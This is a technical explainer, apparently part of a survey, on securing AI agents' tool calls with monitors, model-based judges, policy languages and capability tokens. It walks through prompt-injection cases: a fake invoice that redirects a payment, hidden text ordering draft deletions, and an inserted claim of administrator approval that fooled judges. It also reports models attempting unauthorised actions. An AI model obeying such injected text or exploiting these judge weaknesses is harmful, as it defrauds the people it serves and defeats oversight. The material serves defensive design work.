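Suppose the firm buys paper from two merchants and doesn't want either to learn the other's prices. The assistant writes to the first merchant, "We can offer €4.10 a box." This reveals something about the second merchant's price if the assistant chose the figure because that merchant charges €4.20, but not if it would have written the same sentence whatever the second merchant charged. The email is identical in both cases, so you can't tell from even a perfect record of the run which one occurred.

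Schneider attributes the problem to the fact that a confidentiality rule depends on comparing runs, while an execution monitor has access to only one. The rule requires that what the recipient receives not vary with the secret. A cap, by contrast, applies to each run separately.

The firm could run the assistant twice with different secret prices and compare the outputs, but the comparison wouldn't always show whether the assistant leaks them. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers programs that publish a report after reading one of two secret memos. Two reports that match so far may differ later. If one run produces no more output, it may have stopped or may only be slow, so an apparent difference doesn't always prove a leak. Two runs of a language model can also differ by chance.

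Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule in place of confidentiality itself. Schneider's ban on sending after a file read is a crude example, since it stops the agent from sending even "Thank you, received" after it has read any file. Label tracking is more precise. It marks the rival's price list and anything the list may have influenced, and the monitor checks each message for the mark before it leaves. This rule is a safety property of a single run. It also causes some false refusals, because a marked message may not contain the secret. If the tracking misses a route by which the secret can influence a message, the rule no longer guarantees confidentiality.

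### Programs the agent writes

Many agents write a script and run it instead of making each call separately. The invoice assistant might write one that compares a month of invoices with orders and pays those that match. A firm might want to inspect the script and approve it only if it can never make a forbidden payment.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checkable set of rules can approve all safe programs without also approving some unsafe ones. A set of rules is checkable if each approval comes with finite evidence that a machine can verify. The result holds even if the checker can read the program's code and there is no time limit on finding the evidence.

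The proof uses programs that run a computation without visible effects, then open a safe if the computation finishes. Opening the safe stands for any forbidden action. Such a program never opens the safe exactly when its computation runs forever, so a complete set of rules would supply a finite proof of this for every computation that never finishes. If a computation does finish, running it will eventually show that. Running each computation while searching for a proof that it never finishes would therefore settle the question for every computation, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

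Such a program can be short and readable. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A script could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it found an exception. The script never opens the safe if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle notes that no exception exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a test that runs the script for a million steps would find nothing wrong even if the conjecture is false.

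Adding more rules doesn't remove the problem. For any set of rules that approves only safe programs, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own approval and takes the forbidden action, opening the safe, only if it finds one. Approving this program would make it unsafe, so the rules can't approve it. The program therefore never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program that the rules fail to approve. It is only slightly longer than the checker, by about 940 characters in tests on four checkers.

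Time limits make the question answerable. If a script may run for at most an hour, the checker can run it in a sandbox for an hour and record what the script does. But no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction that arrived early would be wrong.

Inspection can still settle many scripts. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small test language. For 98.2% of them, sound methods determined whether the program would ever take the forbidden action. In a larger random sample, unsafe programs rarely ran for long before their first violation. These results are less reassuring for an agent under prompt injection, because an attacker may be choosing the program. A firm can also approve only restricted scripts, such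 as those without loops, and accept that this will reject some safe ones.

The theorem also doesn't rule out run-time checks. Pérez-Acle lists monitors that intercept a forbidden operation among the ways around the result. A monitor doesn't have to predict whether the script will ever pay the wrong account, because it checks each payment as the script requests it. If a Goldbach script runs in a sandbox that can reach the payment service only through the gateway, the gateway will refuse the payment when the script finds an exception.

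### The case for model-based judges

Fixed rules help little when a call is permitted in general but makes no sense in context. Google's semantic governance policies use a model to check for such calls. In *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that the feature was in preview and described Google's example of a finance team's agent. The agent can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one written rule is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses until the earnings release.

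In the example, the judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. In a third case, the agent reads a planning document containing hidden text that tells it to delete the drafts in a folder. The agent has a tool for this, but the judge blocks the call because the user didn't ask for it. A fixed rule banning all deletions would make the tool useless. A rule that allowed only the deletions the user wanted would need some way to interpret the request.

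According to Google Cloud's documentation, the gateway intercepts each tool call the agent's model proposes. It sends the call to a second language model, along with the conversation, the list of tools and the company's rules in plain English. The second model checks that the call matches the user's intent and complies with the rules. If the call fails either check, the gateway replaces it with a denial and a reason.

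Google doesn't present the judge as a substitute for fixed controls. Its documentation calls access permissions and rate limits essential, and Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer who warns that the judge's verdicts may vary. The engineer also says the system doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece. An auditor should check whether the agent uses streaming, because its calls could then bypass the judge entirely.

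The judge is also limited by its evidence. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user says a named vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the call because the conversation documents the approval. Google presents this as correct behaviour, but a user who invented the approval would get the same result. A fixed rule could require an approval record that only the manager's account can create.

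Google recommends writing rules with specific numbers, such as a $50 limit on account credits, instead of words like "reasonable", because language models handle numbers better. An ordinary program can also check such rules exactly, so they probably belong in the fixed policy.

Microsoft made the opposite choice for its own agent-governance toolkit. Its *ADR 0004* (2026), a design record from March, bars language models from the allow-or-deny decision. It argues that decisions should be reproducible, easy to explain, light enough on computation to make before every action, and independent of whether an outside model is available. The drawback it acknowledges is that any subtle reading of text has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft policies or review the findings of a trial run.

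The two positions conflict less on security than they appear to. A judge that can only add refusals can't let through a payment that the fixed rules forbid, even if its verdict is wrong. This follows from Schneider's result on combining monitors. Microsoft's objections about speed, repeatability and outages still apply, as does the question of how many legitimate calls the judge would block.

### Missed violations and false blocks

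A judge gives each proposed action a score, and the gate blocks actions above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate actions. For a single decision, Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to find the lowest rate of false blocks achievable at each rate of misses. No wrapper or combination of judges can beat that limit using the same information, but a gate with better information can, such as a reliable record of where an account number came from.

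If a judge misses 5% of violations and its errors are independent, an attacker who gets 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). A fixed rule that checks the right fact has no miss rate, so repeating the call doesn't help.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The method used a sample of known violations to set a threshold that would keep expected misses below a chosen rate. At a target of 5%, it blocked every instruction for every judge. The small sample is enough to explain this. Half of the 35 attacks leaves 17 or 18 for setting the threshold, and the standard method adds one miss as a precaution, so even a judge that caught all 18 would be given a miss rate of 1 in 19, or 5.3%, which is above the target. At a target of 10%, the judge that Ray examined most closely, Gemma-2-9B, missed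 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

These were instructions without the surrounding conversation, so judges may do better with more context. But context also gives an attacker a way to influence the judge. When Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's prior approval, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. A guarantee based on ordinary violations therefore doesn't hold when an attacker can add text to the judge's input.

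Ray also ran a small agent 949 times with each of two judges and 949 times without one.

| Gate | Attack success rate | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | – | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most of the attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one blocked far fewer calls, and its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. Both judges are small by current standards, so these results are a poor guide to how well a leading model would do. They do show that a low attack rate means little unless the rate of false blocks is reported with it.

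Refusals can also change what the agent does next. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, the larger judge stopped 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but another 22 attacks succeeded only with it. Ray proves that this effect can't, in general, be predicted from only the judge's scores and runs without blocking. Two agents may behave identically until the first refusal, and then one may stop while the other tries a new violation. The firm therefore has to test a judge with its blocking switched on.

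### Combining fixed rules with a judge

The firm can limit the judge's mistakes by splitting each rule into a part that a program can check and a part that needs judgement. Ray's personal-data rule is easy to split. It allows any email to a recipient on the approved list, so the judge only needs to check emails to other addresses for personal data.

Suppose the assistant sends 200 harmless emails a week, 180 of them to approved addresses. A judge that wrongly blocks 78% of harmless messages would stop 156 if it examined them all, but only about 16 if it examined just the 20 sent to other addresses. Examining fewer messages also reduces delays and costs, and limits how many messages an outage can hold up.

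The fixed checks on the account and the caps should run on every payment, and the judge should not be able to override them. The judge could still usefully refuse a payment that passes them, for example when an approved paper merchant sends an invoice for legal services. If the judge is unavailable, the monitor should refuse the calls that depend on it. The log should record which check refused each call, because a later test can reproduce a fixed rule's refusal exactly but may get a different verdict from the judge.

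## Writing the policy and finding its mistakes

Somebody has to write the fixed checks on accounts and amounts. Most developers build agents with a framework, a software library that connects a model to tools. Frameworks come with a weaker control, which rejects calls to any tool that isn't on a list the developer provides. Like Anderson's matrix, that list determines whether the invoice assistant may call the payment tool, but not which payments it may make.

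### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls the tool list a capability gate, a term unrelated to Hardy's capabilities. Frameworks lack per-call authorisation, which checks whether a particular call, with its arguments, is allowed for the current user and session.

The study, published in June 2026, audited the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. It looked for a deterministic check on argument values that runs before the tool does and fails closed. None of the three had one by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. They can check the format of those arguments, but an attacker's account number has the same format as a merchant's. Developers who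 want a person to approve calls have to add that step themselves. Stripe's toolkit limits the permitted actions and the scope of the key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

The frameworks leave authorisation to the developer, and the danger is that a developer assumes the tool list enforces it. In a demonstration, LangChain's default code ran a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that any of this is a vulnerability, and the audit didn't cover Stripe's remote servers, which may check more.

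Models do produce such calls. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. The test software prevented these attempts from having any real effect.

### ScopeGate's five checks

ScopeGate is Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor. It applies five checks in order.

1. The policy must list the tool.
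2. Every argument that the policy restricts must have a value on the approved list for that argument.
3. In a payment or refund, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the policy requires an idempotency key for the tool, trusted software must have supplied one. This is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
5. ScopeGate refuses any call that hasn't passed all the other checks, including when a check causes an error.

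An early version got the third check wrong by refusing an amount only if it was greater than 1,000. Computers have a special value called NaN, "not a number", for the results of undefined calculations such as 0/0. The comparison "NaN > 1,000" is false, so the check allowed NaN. The corrected version allows an amount only if it is finite and within the range. NaN fails that test, so the check refuses it. Refusal should be the default inside each check as well as for the policy as a whole.

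A suite of 48 attacks exposed the bug. Other attacks in the suite used look-alike letters, invisible characters and values of the wrong type. The corrected version refused all 48. In another test, an attacking model received ScopeGate's reasons for refusal and had 40 attempts to get past it. The model made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the results don't rule out other attacks. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to estimate how often a policy would block legitimate work.

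The published algorithm also leaves some work to the developer. It ignores arguments that the policy doesn't restrict, so a call could add a currency argument and pay 940 in a currency worth more than the euro. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so ten payments of €900 would all pass. The fourth check only confirms that a key is present, so the payment service has to detect any duplicate.

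### A payment rule for the invoice assistant

To write its own policy, the firm could add an order number to the payment tool's arguments, so that the monitor can compare each payment with the firm's order book.

```
pay_invoice(supplier, account, amount, order)
  ALLOW only if all of these are true:
    1. the call has exactly these four arguments
    2. supplier is on the approved list
    3. account equals the account on that supplier's record
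    4. amount is a finite number from €0.01 to €1,000.00
    5. order is in the order book, belongs to that supplier,
       and has a price of at least amount
    6. order has no payment against it, finished or in progress
  when allowing: mark order as "payment in progress"
```

read_inbox()
  ALLOW

any other call, or any check that errors or times out
  REFUSE
```

Suppose order 118 is a genuine order from the paper merchant for €940. The table shows how the rule applies to an honest payment and to the attacker's version.

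| Line | Honest call | Call with the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arguments | Passes | Passes |
| 2. Supplier | Passes: the merchant is on the list | Passes: the merchant is on the list |
| 3. Account | Passes: it matches the record | Fails: it doesn't match the record |
| 4. Amount | Passes: €940 is in the range | Not reached |
| 5. Order | Passes: order 118 has a price of €940 | Not reached |
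| 6. Duplicate | Passes: order 118 has no payment yet | Not reached |
| Outcome | The monitor marks the order and forwards the payment | The monitor refuses, and the payment service receives nothing |

If the assistant repeats the honest call, line 6 refuses it. The rule detects repeats by the firm's order number because the invoice number comes from the supplier's email, and an attacker could send the same invoice under ten different numbers. The monitor has to check and mark the order in a single step, or two simultaneous calls could both pass.

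Line 5 stops an attacker from inflating a €94 order to €940. It also refuses a legitimate invoice with an unexpected delivery charge, and the bookkeeper would then have to pay that invoice by hand. The daily caps aren't in this rule because they need running totals.

The firm could go further and remove the account from the tool's arguments, so that the payment service looks it up from the supplier's name. The model could not then specify a wrong account. One reason to keep the account argument is that the bookkeeper can learn from a refusal on line 3 that a supplier's mailbox may be compromised.

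### Rules that depend on earlier events

Line 6 depends on the past, but the monitor only has to look up one fact about one order. Other rules concern how events relate to each other. Suppose the firm lets the assistant pay a new supplier once the bookkeeper has confirmed that supplier's account. If several agents share the work, a log might contain a confirmation followed by a payment, even though the confirmation went to a different agent and concerned a different supplier.

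Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) address this with PCAS, presented in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. PCAS records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the events that depend on it. When an agent proposes an action, its monitor follows the arrows backwards to find everything the action depends on, and applies the rules to that history.

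Developers write the rules in a language based on Datalog, in which a program derives new facts from known ones. Two rules, paraphrased here, define dependence:

```
later depends on earlier  if  an arrow runs from earlier to later
later depends on earlier  if  later depends on middle
                              and an arrow runs from earlier to middle
```

The second rule can use its own results, so it covers any number of earlier steps, including those taken by other agents. Datalog programs are guaranteed to finish in reasonable time, which matters when every action has to wait for a policy decision. As in AWS's gateway, an action is allowed only if a permission matches it and no prohibition does.

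In one test, a team of agents looked for evidence linking drugs to health problems. An agent could query the US drug-label database only if a supervisor had approved that agent in the same session and the user had the right role. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. PCAS blocked all such queries, and the agents reached the correct answer in every trial with or without it. PCAS increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, mainly because agents tried to query first and had to go back for approval.

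The February 2026 paper reported an improvement from 48% to 93% on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, but called this figure policy compliance in one place and the pass rate in another. A later revision, which renames the system FORGE, reports much smaller gains in completed tasks, from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a retailer. The monitor blocked nothing in most tasks. Where it did block an action, completion rose by 31 percentage points for the airline and 8 for the retailer, probably because an agent that is stopped before a forbidden step can still finish the task properly.

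The graph can't show which message influenced the model. A tool call depends on the whole conversation before it, so once the bookkeeper has confirmed the paper merchant's account, a later payment to a timber merchant in the same conversation also depends on that confirmation. The rule therefore has to check that the payment goes to the same account the bookkeeper confirmed.

VIGIL, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, published in June, has a notation for this. A rule can use a variable to tie two events to the same value:

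```
pay(account = x)  only after  confirm(account = x)
```

VIGIL records each tool call as an event with an action, named arguments, an output, and a success or error status. Before the next call runs, VIGIL uses a logic solver to check whether that call and the events so far are consistent with the rule. If they aren't, it blocks the call and identifies the event that broke the rule. The record must be complete because the violation here is a missing confirmation.

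The evaluation used 152 labelled runs, of which 72 broke a rule in the documentation of the tools they used. VIGIL detected 69 of these and wrongly flagged eight of the 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec and Progent, which check each call separately, detected 34 and 40, and a language model that judged whole runs detected 48. VIGIL's advantage almost disappeared on AgentDojo, where most violations are visible in a single call. A firm whose rules concern single payments would therefore gain little from VIGIL.

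Li, Chen and colleagues also say that PCAS lacks the memory to enforce rules about earlier events. This seems to conflict with PCAS's design, which keeps a graph of those events to enforce such rules.

VIGIL's mistakes came from two sources. It missed a violation inside a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file, because neither step appeared as a tool call. One of the false alarms came from an error in the policy. VIGIL uses a language model to translate written documentation into rules, and the model turned a restriction on bulk calendar changes into a restriction on all calendar changes. The solver applied that rule correctly and so flagged someone rescheduling a single event.

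### Who writes the policy

Mellafe Zuvic would not let a model write any part of a policy. If the agent's model can set or extend its own permissions, an injection that corrupts a call can also corrupt the rule that should stop it. The ban also covers models writing policies before deployment or supplying entries for an approved list. It would exclude PCAS's test policies, which Palumbo and colleagues wrote with a coding model's help and then reviewed by hand.

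The case for having a model write the policy is that an operator can't foresee every task. *Trident* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email about a company event, which contains an invoice and some other requests. A hand-written policy for all office work would have to let the agent pay any approved vendor and share files with any colleague. An injected instruction could then get the agent to send the attendees' dietary and access needs to the whole company. A model that reads the employee's request could write a narrower policy for that task.

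How far Mellafe Zuvic's objection applies depends on what the policy-writing model reads. *Trident* reports that Progent has a model write a policy from the user's request and update it as tool results arrive. Those results can contain an attacker's text, which can cause the model to widen the policy. When the testers approved every update, attacks succeeded in 7% to 42% of runs, depending on the model. Progent's policies can also be too narrow. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that the policies often permitted only the argument values the model had anticipated, and so blocked legitimate calls.

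*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) keeps the initial policy writer away from untrusted text. The writer is a model that reads only the user's request and tool descriptions that the operator has reviewed. It lists permissions, each with a limit on its use and a condition for every argument. The condition can require an exact value from the request or a trusted record, require a value from a named field of an earlier tool result, or leave the argument free. Ordinary code then replaces the model's description of what each tool does with the operator's description, so a payment isn't treated as a harmless read if the model mislabels it. If the user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, the permission allows one payment of that amount to that recipient, so a repeat payment or a payment to anyone else fails.

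The second type of condition is only as reliable as the source it names. If the bookkeeper tells the assistant to "pay what the paper merchant's email asks for", the model might write a rule requiring the account number to appear in that email. In the invoice attack, the email contains the attacker's account number, so the rule would allow the payment. ToolFence would block an account number planted in another message, but stopping the invoice attack requires a rule that takes the account number from the firm's own records.

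ToolFence also lets a separate model add permissions during the task, when a call needs one that the initial policy left out. This model reviews the request, including the arguments that the agent proposed, which an attacker may have chosen. On AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to zero and lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by two percentage points. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, 29% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 76% without a defence.

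In *Trident*, an administrator writes a root policy that applies to every task, and a model narrows it for the current task. The model writes the task policy from the user's request, the root policy and the tool definitions. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, a deterministic checker checks whether the root policy also allows every call and sequence of calls that the task policy allows. If the check fails, the checker returns a counterexample and the model tries again.

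Some details are still unknown at that point, such as which vendor sent the invoice. For these, the administrator provides templates with a blank, such as one payment of up to $5,000 to an account from a vendor record. The model can select a template and lower its limit, but it can't write a new one. When the agent looks up the vendor, the monitor fills in the account from the record and doesn't accept an account number from the email. If the agent later needs something outside the task policy, the monitor asks the user. If the agent could ask the policy-writing model instead, injected text could influence the rules through that request.

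This design answers most of Mellafe Zuvic's objection. An injection can't reach the model that writes the policy, and if that model makes a mistake or has a hidden flaw, the root policy still limits the damage. But somebody has to write the root policy well. In one experiment, *Trident* replaced its root policy with a generic one that allowed all reading and required a task rule or the user's approval for every change. With GPT-4.1, the share of tasks completed under attack fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%. If the user approved every request, attack success rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. The hand-written policy made little difference to these scores, but it prevents a hurried user from approving a payment to an account that isn't on file.

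Models can also help write the policy before deployment. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues compile company policy documents into code that runs before each tool call, and a person can inspect this code before it goes live. AgentGuardian learns policies from records of earlier runs. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) notes that this may cover new situations but gives up the guarantees of a fixed policy. The learned rules could also permit whatever the agent did wrong in those runs.

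The invoice assistant does the same job every day, so the firm would gain little from having a model write the policy. The bookkeeper can read six conditions and tell whether they are right. For a general office assistant, it seems better to write the outer limit by hand and have an isolated model narrow it.

### Checking the policy before deployment

A policy can mistakenly block calls that a legitimate task needs, or allow calls that the firm would want to refuse. The same policy can do both, so making it stricter or looser overall won't necessarily fix it.

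AGENTCAP, the authorisation layer by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, includes an analyser that checks, before any agent runs, whether a policy grants too much or too little permission. Each policy lists permissions, what an agent must already hold to obtain each one, and which permissions an agent may not hold together. To find excess permission, the analyser works out which combinations are possible and looks for dangerous ones, such as access to sensitive data alongside a channel to the outside world. To find missing permission, it uses a list of workflows that agents need to complete, supplied by the policy's author, and reports any whose permissions an agent can't hold together.

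On a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the analyser checked all 28 pairs. The policy prohibited six of them, and no permitted combination joined access to sensitive data with outside communication. The analyser also found that no agent could obtain the permission to delete a customer, because the rule on which permissions an agent must already hold conflicted with a rule on which permissions it may not hold together.

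This kind of conflict is easy to create. Suppose the invoice firm requires the assistant to have permission to read the inbox before it can get permission to pay. Later, somebody worried about injections adds a rule that no agent may hold both permissions. Each rule sounds sensible, but together they block every payment. The firm would notice within a day, but a conflict over a rare task, such as deleting a customer, could go unnoticed until somebody needed to do it.

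AGENTCAP can also make a rule stricter than its author intended. If a policy says that an agent may not hold three kinds of permission together, the compiler bans each pair, so the agent can't hold even two of them.

The analyser checks permissions rather than the values of arguments, so it can't detect whether a payment rule checks the account. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests, some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy didn't restrict an argument that the attacker had chosen, or because the attacker's value arrived through a field that the policy hadn't labelled. They suggest extending the analyser to flag such gaps. *Trident*'s checker does check arguments, but it compares one policy with another, so it would find a task policy with a higher payment limit than the root policy, but not a root policy whose limit is too high.

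To catch mistakes in individual conditions, the firm can keep a set of test calls, each with its correct decision, and run them whenever the policy changes. The calls in the table cover some of the likely mistakes in the payment rule. Each call is legitimate apart from the change described in its row.

| Test call | Correct decision | Mistake that a wrong result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An amount of exactly €1,000.00 | Allow | The rule says "less than" instead of "at most" |
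| An amount of NaN | Refuse | The rule only looks for amounts above the limit |
| An extra argument that sets the currency | Refuse | The monitor ignores arguments that the rule doesn't mention |
| A supplier's name with one look-alike letter | Refuse | The monitor matches names too loosely |
| A first payment to a supplier added this morning | Allow | The monitor is using an old copy of the list |
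| A second payment for the same order | Refuse | The monitor doesn't mark orders, or marks them too late |

The test set should include plenty of calls that the monitor ought to allow, because a policy that refused everything would pass all four refusal tests in the table.

Once the assistant is in use, the bookkeeper can find where the rule is too strict by reading the list of refusals, especially when one line keeps blocking legitimate invoices. To find where the rule is too loose, the bookkeeper has to check the payments the monitor allowed for any that the firm would not have approved.

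## Issuing, delegating and revoking capability tokens

When the policy allows a call, that decision has to reach the program that runs the tool. A gateway that decides and forwards the call in one step doesn't need a token for this. A capability token is useful when the decision and the tool are on different machines, or when one agent hands part of its work to another. The token carries the permission, so the receiving program can check it without running the policy again. There also has to be a way to revoke the permission, which is harder than granting it.

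### From capability lists to macaroons

The chapter *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to a 1966 design by Dennis and Van Horn of MIT for computers that run several users' programs at once. In their design, each computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded what the computation could do with it, such as read it but not write to it. A program could start a subordinate computation and grant it only capabilities that the program itself had, with the same rights or fewer. It could also revoke them.

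A supervisor program kept the lists, so no user's program could forge an entry. The supervisor can't protect a permission that is sent between machines as a token. The holder has the token in its own memory and can try to alter it, so cryptography has to prevent forgery instead.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, proposed a simple way to do this for cloud services. A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats, and a code that protects them. The code comes from HMAC, a function that combines a message with a secret key. Without the key, nobody can compute the right code for a different message. If a payment service issued a macaroon to the invoice firm, the codes might run like this:

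```
code 0 = HMAC(service's secret key, token number)
code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "action is pay_invoice")
code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "supplier is the timber merchant")
code 3 = HMAC(code 2, "amount is at most €480")
```

The macaroon contains the token number, the caveats and only the last code in the chain. Any holder can add a caveat without contacting the payment service, by using that code as the key to compute the next code. To remove a caveat, the holder would need an earlier code, and HMAC can't be run backwards to find it. The payment service has the secret key, so it can recompute the chain and test each caveat against the request. A holder can therefore narrow the permission before passing the macaroon on, but can't widen it.

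Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the target service can verify this form of macaroon, because verification needs the service's key. The macaroon is also a bearer credential, so a thief can use a copy unless a caveat ties it to a particular client. An agent could leak a token that appears in its prompt. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests that separate wallet software send credentials directly to the verifier and tell the agent only whether the check passed.

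### What a signature proves

AGENTCAP, the authorisation layer by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, uses a public-key signature instead of HMAC. The policy engine signs each token with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but not create one.

A valid signature proves that the policy engine granted exactly these permissions and that nobody has changed the token since. The signature stays valid even after the agent has used the token or the bookkeeper has revoked it, because neither changes the token's contents. A gateway can check the token's expiry time against a clock, but it needs current records to find out about revocation and earlier uses. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* concludes that revocation is extremely hard, or even impossible, if the receiver checks everything offline.

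### AGENTCAP's token, field by field

Suppose the invoice assistant proposes to pay the timber merchant €480 for order 131. The firm wants the permission to last 30 seconds and cover one use, the same limits as in AGENTCAP's sample banking policy. The token that grants this permission has 13 fields.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Token identifier | 7731 | Lets the gateway look up revocation and remaining uses |
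| Agent | Invoice assistant | Prevents another agent from presenting the token |
| Action | Write | States the kind of operation |
| Resource | Bank transfers | States what the operation may affect |
| Declared intent | Pay a bill | Ties the token to one purpose |
| Session | This morning's run | Prevents use in an unrelated run |
| Trust score | 0.85 | Records the agent's score at issue |
| Issue time | 10:00:00 | Records when the permission began |
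| Expiry | 10:00:30 | Sets when it ends |
| Call budget | 1 | Limits the number of uses |
| Prerequisites | Check the balance | Lists permissions the agent needed first |
| Exclusion groups | Financial writes | Identifies combinations the policy forbids |
| Audit reference | Entry 5102 | Points to the record of the decision |

The policy engine issues the token only if seven conditions hold, and it checks them in this order:

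1. The system hasn't confined the agent to a sandbox after earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The tool corresponds to a capability in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score meets the threshold.
6. The agent holds a valid token for every prerequisite in the same session.
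7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

The model declares the intent itself, so an agent under prompt injection can declare that it is paying a bill. The field only stops the agent from using the token later for a different purpose. The sixth condition can also cause trouble when tokens have short lifetimes. If the token for checking the balance expires while the model reads an invoice, the agent has to get another before it can pay.

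When an agent presents a token, the gateway verifies the signature and checks when the token expires, whether it has been revoked and how many uses remain. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token and that the call matches the token's action and resource.

None of the 13 fields contains the amount or the recipient. AGENTCAP checks the recipient when it issues the token, then relies on the trusted wrapper around the agent's tools to send the same call to the gateway. If the wrapper changed the recipient, the checks on action and resource would still pass. The firm can remove this dependence by adding a fourteenth field that holds the call's exact arguments. The gateway would then handle the following requests like this.

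| Time | Call presented with the token | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:03 | €480 to the attacker's account | Refuse, because the recipient doesn't match |
| 10:00:05 | €480 to the timber merchant's account on record | Allow, and reduce the remaining uses to zero |
| 10:00:09 | The same payment again | Refuse, because no uses remain |

If a slow tool had delayed the assistant so that it first presented the token at 10:00:41, the gateway would have refused the payment because the token had expired. Changing the expiry to 10:01:00 wouldn't have helped, because the signature would no longer have matched.

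Issuing a new token for every call takes little time. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median of 67 microseconds to issue a token and 80 microseconds to verify one. SAFEHARNESS, a security architecture by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), instead issues its tokens once, at the start of a session, with limits on time and number of uses. If the assistant then opens a malicious email, a payment token issued that way already exists, so the protection depends on the separate checks that SAFEHARNESS runs on each call.

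### Delegating a permission

An agent that splits up its work may need to pass on some of its authority. AGENTCAP allows this only within a session, and only between types of agent that the policy pairs, such as a supervisor and a worker. The new token must meet these conditions:

```
child's action   =  parent's action
child's resource =  parent's resource
child's budget   ≤  parent's budget
child's expiry   ≤  parent's expiry
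child's depth    <  parent's depth
```

Depth is the number of further delegations the token allows. Because it falls at every step, no chain can go on forever.

Suppose a coordinating agent has permission to read the timber merchant's invoices. It delegates that permission to an invoice reader, which delegates it to an agent that extracts text from PDFs.

| | Coordinator | Invoice reader | PDF extractor |
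|---|---|---|---|
| Action and resource | Read the timber merchant's invoices | Same | Same |
| Uses | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Expiry | 10:10 | 10:05 | 10:02 |
| Depth | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Signer | Policy engine | Coordinator | Invoice reader |

When the extractor presents its token at 10:01, the gateway works back through the chain.

1. It verifies the invoice reader's signature on the extractor's token and checks that nobody has revoked the token. It then compares the limits: 3 is no more than 10, 10:02 is no later than 10:05, and 0 is less than 1.
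2. It does the same for the invoice reader's token, which the coordinator signed. The limits pass again, because 10 is no more than 20, 10:05 is no later than 10:10, and 1 is less than 2.
3. It verifies the policy engine's signature on the coordinator's token and checks that this token is still valid.

The gateway never reuses the result of an earlier check, so revoking the coordinator's token also stops the other two agents. Each token must grant no more than its immediate parent, which guarantees that it grants no more than the original. If the invoice reader had tried to give the extractor a token lasting until 10:07, the gateway would have rejected it because the invoice reader's own token expires sooner, even though the coordinator's lasts until 10:10.

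In two controlled scenarios, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. However, the rule alone does not limit total uses across tokens. The invoice reader could give ten uses to each of two extractors, and both tokens would satisfy the rule. To keep the total within ten, the system also needs a shared count of uses.

AGENTCAP's requirement that the resource stay the same makes chains easy to check, but it also prevents an agent with access to every supplier's invoices from delegating access to just one supplier's. Macaroons allow this with an extra caveat. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists useful caveats for a subagent, including a task identifier, a time limit and a restriction on recipients. The program that verifies the token has to be able to interpret every caveat, and it should refuse the request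 if it can't.

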